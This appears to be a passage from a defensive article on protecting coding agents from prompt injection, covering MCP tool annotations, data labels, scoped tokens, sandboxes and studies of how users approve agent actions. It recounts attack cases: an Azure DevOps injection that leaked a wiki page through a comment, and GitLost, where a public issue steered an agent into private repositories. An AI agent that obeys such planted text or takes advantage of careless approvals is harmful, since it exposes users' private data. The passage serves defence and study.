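GitHub Copilot CLI, one of the two agents in Manifold's demonstration, also has an experimental, opt-in version. It tracks labels and enforces policies for some tools of the GitHub MCP server, but doesn't yet support other servers. For those, Microsoft offers an open-source gateway, which requires for every tool a description of its output, a labelling function and a policy.

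GitHub Agentic Workflows uses integrity labels to decide what an agent may read. According to GitHub Next, the system also tracks which data came from private repositories, but doesn't yet stop that data from leaving.

### Labels in the protocol

An agent often uses servers from many vendors, so its program can apply such rules only if the servers describe their tools and data in a common form. MCP has had a small vocabulary for tools since March 2025. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four yes-or-no hints, called tool annotations, that a server can attach to a tool:

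| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may be destructive, beyond adding something | True |
| `idempotentHint` | The client can safely repeat the same call | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True |

The hints' defaults assume the worst case, the opposite of Agent Framework's defaults. A client can use the hints to skip confirmation for a read-only tool or show a warning before a destructive one. Nuri, a developer who maintains a guide to the annotations, found in October 2026 that most of the clients tested now act on them and that Anthropic's and OpenAI's directories require them.

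The annotations would have given little warning of the Azure DevOps attack, because each describes a single tool and the harm came from combining tools. A dishonest server can also label a destructive tool as read-only, so clients that follow the specification don't trust annotations from untrusted servers.

Microsoft suggests deriving basic information-flow rules from the annotations. A program could treat results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. It could then allow a read-only, open-world call only when all the arguments are public. But "open world" has no fixed boundary. A company might reasonably describe its own Azure DevOps server as closed, and the program would then treat the contributor's text as trusted.

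Labels on the data itself would be more precise. A draft proposal by GitHub and OpenAI, SEP-1913, would add trust and sensitivity annotations to MCP. A server could mark the data it returns, and the agent's program could refuse to pass private data to an open-world tool. It was one of five open proposals for new annotations in March 2026. Microsoft's prototype works without a new standard because it puts labels in MCP's general metadata field, and it can label each part of a result separately. Clients that don't recognise the labels ignore them, so existing software keeps working but gets no protection.

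### Narrower permissions

Most teams can reduce the damage today without labels by giving the agent a token that opens only the project under review, as The Hacker News recommended after Manifold's report. This restriction doesn't depend on identifying who wrote each piece of text, and it still limits access if the model, the filter and the labels all fail.

A case from July 2026 suggests how much depends on limiting an agent's access. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, an attack by Noma Security on a workflow built with GitHub's system. A public issue steered an agent that could read other repositories, including private ones, and post a public comment. GitHub's system has a firewall, a sandbox and several filters, but the project had given the agent more read access than the job required.

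Giving the agent fewer tools helps in the same way, if the attack needs a tool that the task doesn't. Costa and colleagues tested a version in which the model picks the necessary tools before reading any outside text. With no other protection, successful injections fell from 152 to 20. The remaining attacks presumably used tools that the task also needed. A review agent can do without the pipeline tool, but it usually needs to post comments, which is how the wiki page leaked.

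Jobs that outsiders can start should hold no secrets. This is difficult because the agent needs a key to contact its own language model and often another to use GitHub. GitHub solves this in Agentic Workflows by keeping the keys in separate containers, which are isolated environments on the same machine. The agent sends its requests through these containers, which add the key.

The agent also can't write to GitHub directly. It submits proposed changes, and other software examines them after the agent has stopped. That software allows only the kinds of change the maintainers listed and caps their number, for example at three pull requests per run. It can also remove web addresses from the text. These limits contain spam and theft, but a permitted comment can still be false.

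A sandbox has to cover every tool, as the flaw in the Claude Code GitHub Action showed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because developers have to configure each new capability. Coding agents need compilers, scripts and package downloads, and each exception made for them gives an attacker more to use.

### How carefully people approve

The remaining safeguard is to ask the user before each risky call, which Manifold's demonstration had switched off.

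Surveys suggest that many developers don't look closely at such requests. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents about seven kinds of action and found that 64 percent often approved at least one kind without close review. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent did so. Respondents paid the least attention to requests for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, the group that includes most MCP calls. Knowing about the danger didn't seem to help. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. Heavier users may both hear of more incidents and click through more requests, but the difference remained when the researchers adjusted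 for usage.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combined 18 interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners. In the survey, 47.7 percent of respondents said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved them by default (they could choose more than one answer). Nearly all (98.1 percent) were more willing to grant read-only access, which is what the theft of the wiki page required.

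People probably overstate how carefully they review requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published to explain why the company was replacing most approval requests with an automatic classifier, reports that users approve 97 percent of requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a careful person would approve them too. In a more telling experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

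The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. On the other hand, the Azure DevOps calls look more ordinary than a plainly dangerous command, so reviewers may be less likely to refuse them. If a reviewer had an independent 13.6 percent chance of refusing each of the three suspicious calls (the pipeline, the wiki page and the comment), the chance of refusing at least one would be about 35 percent. Assuming independence probably overstates that chance, since somebody who clicks through one request is likely to click through the next.

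User review can also fail for reasons other than inattention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't give enough information for a sensible decision. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run.

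Information-flow control could make approval requests fewer and more informative. Microsoft's design requests approval only when a call breaks a rule, and the request can name the untrusted source or the people who would gain access. A reviewer would probably take more notice of a warning that a comment will reveal a Payments page to the contributor than of a twentieth request to run a tool. But Microsoft gives no figures on how people respond to these warnings. If a developer configures the system to ask for approval instead of refusing the call, the guarantee no longer holds once the user clicks "approve".
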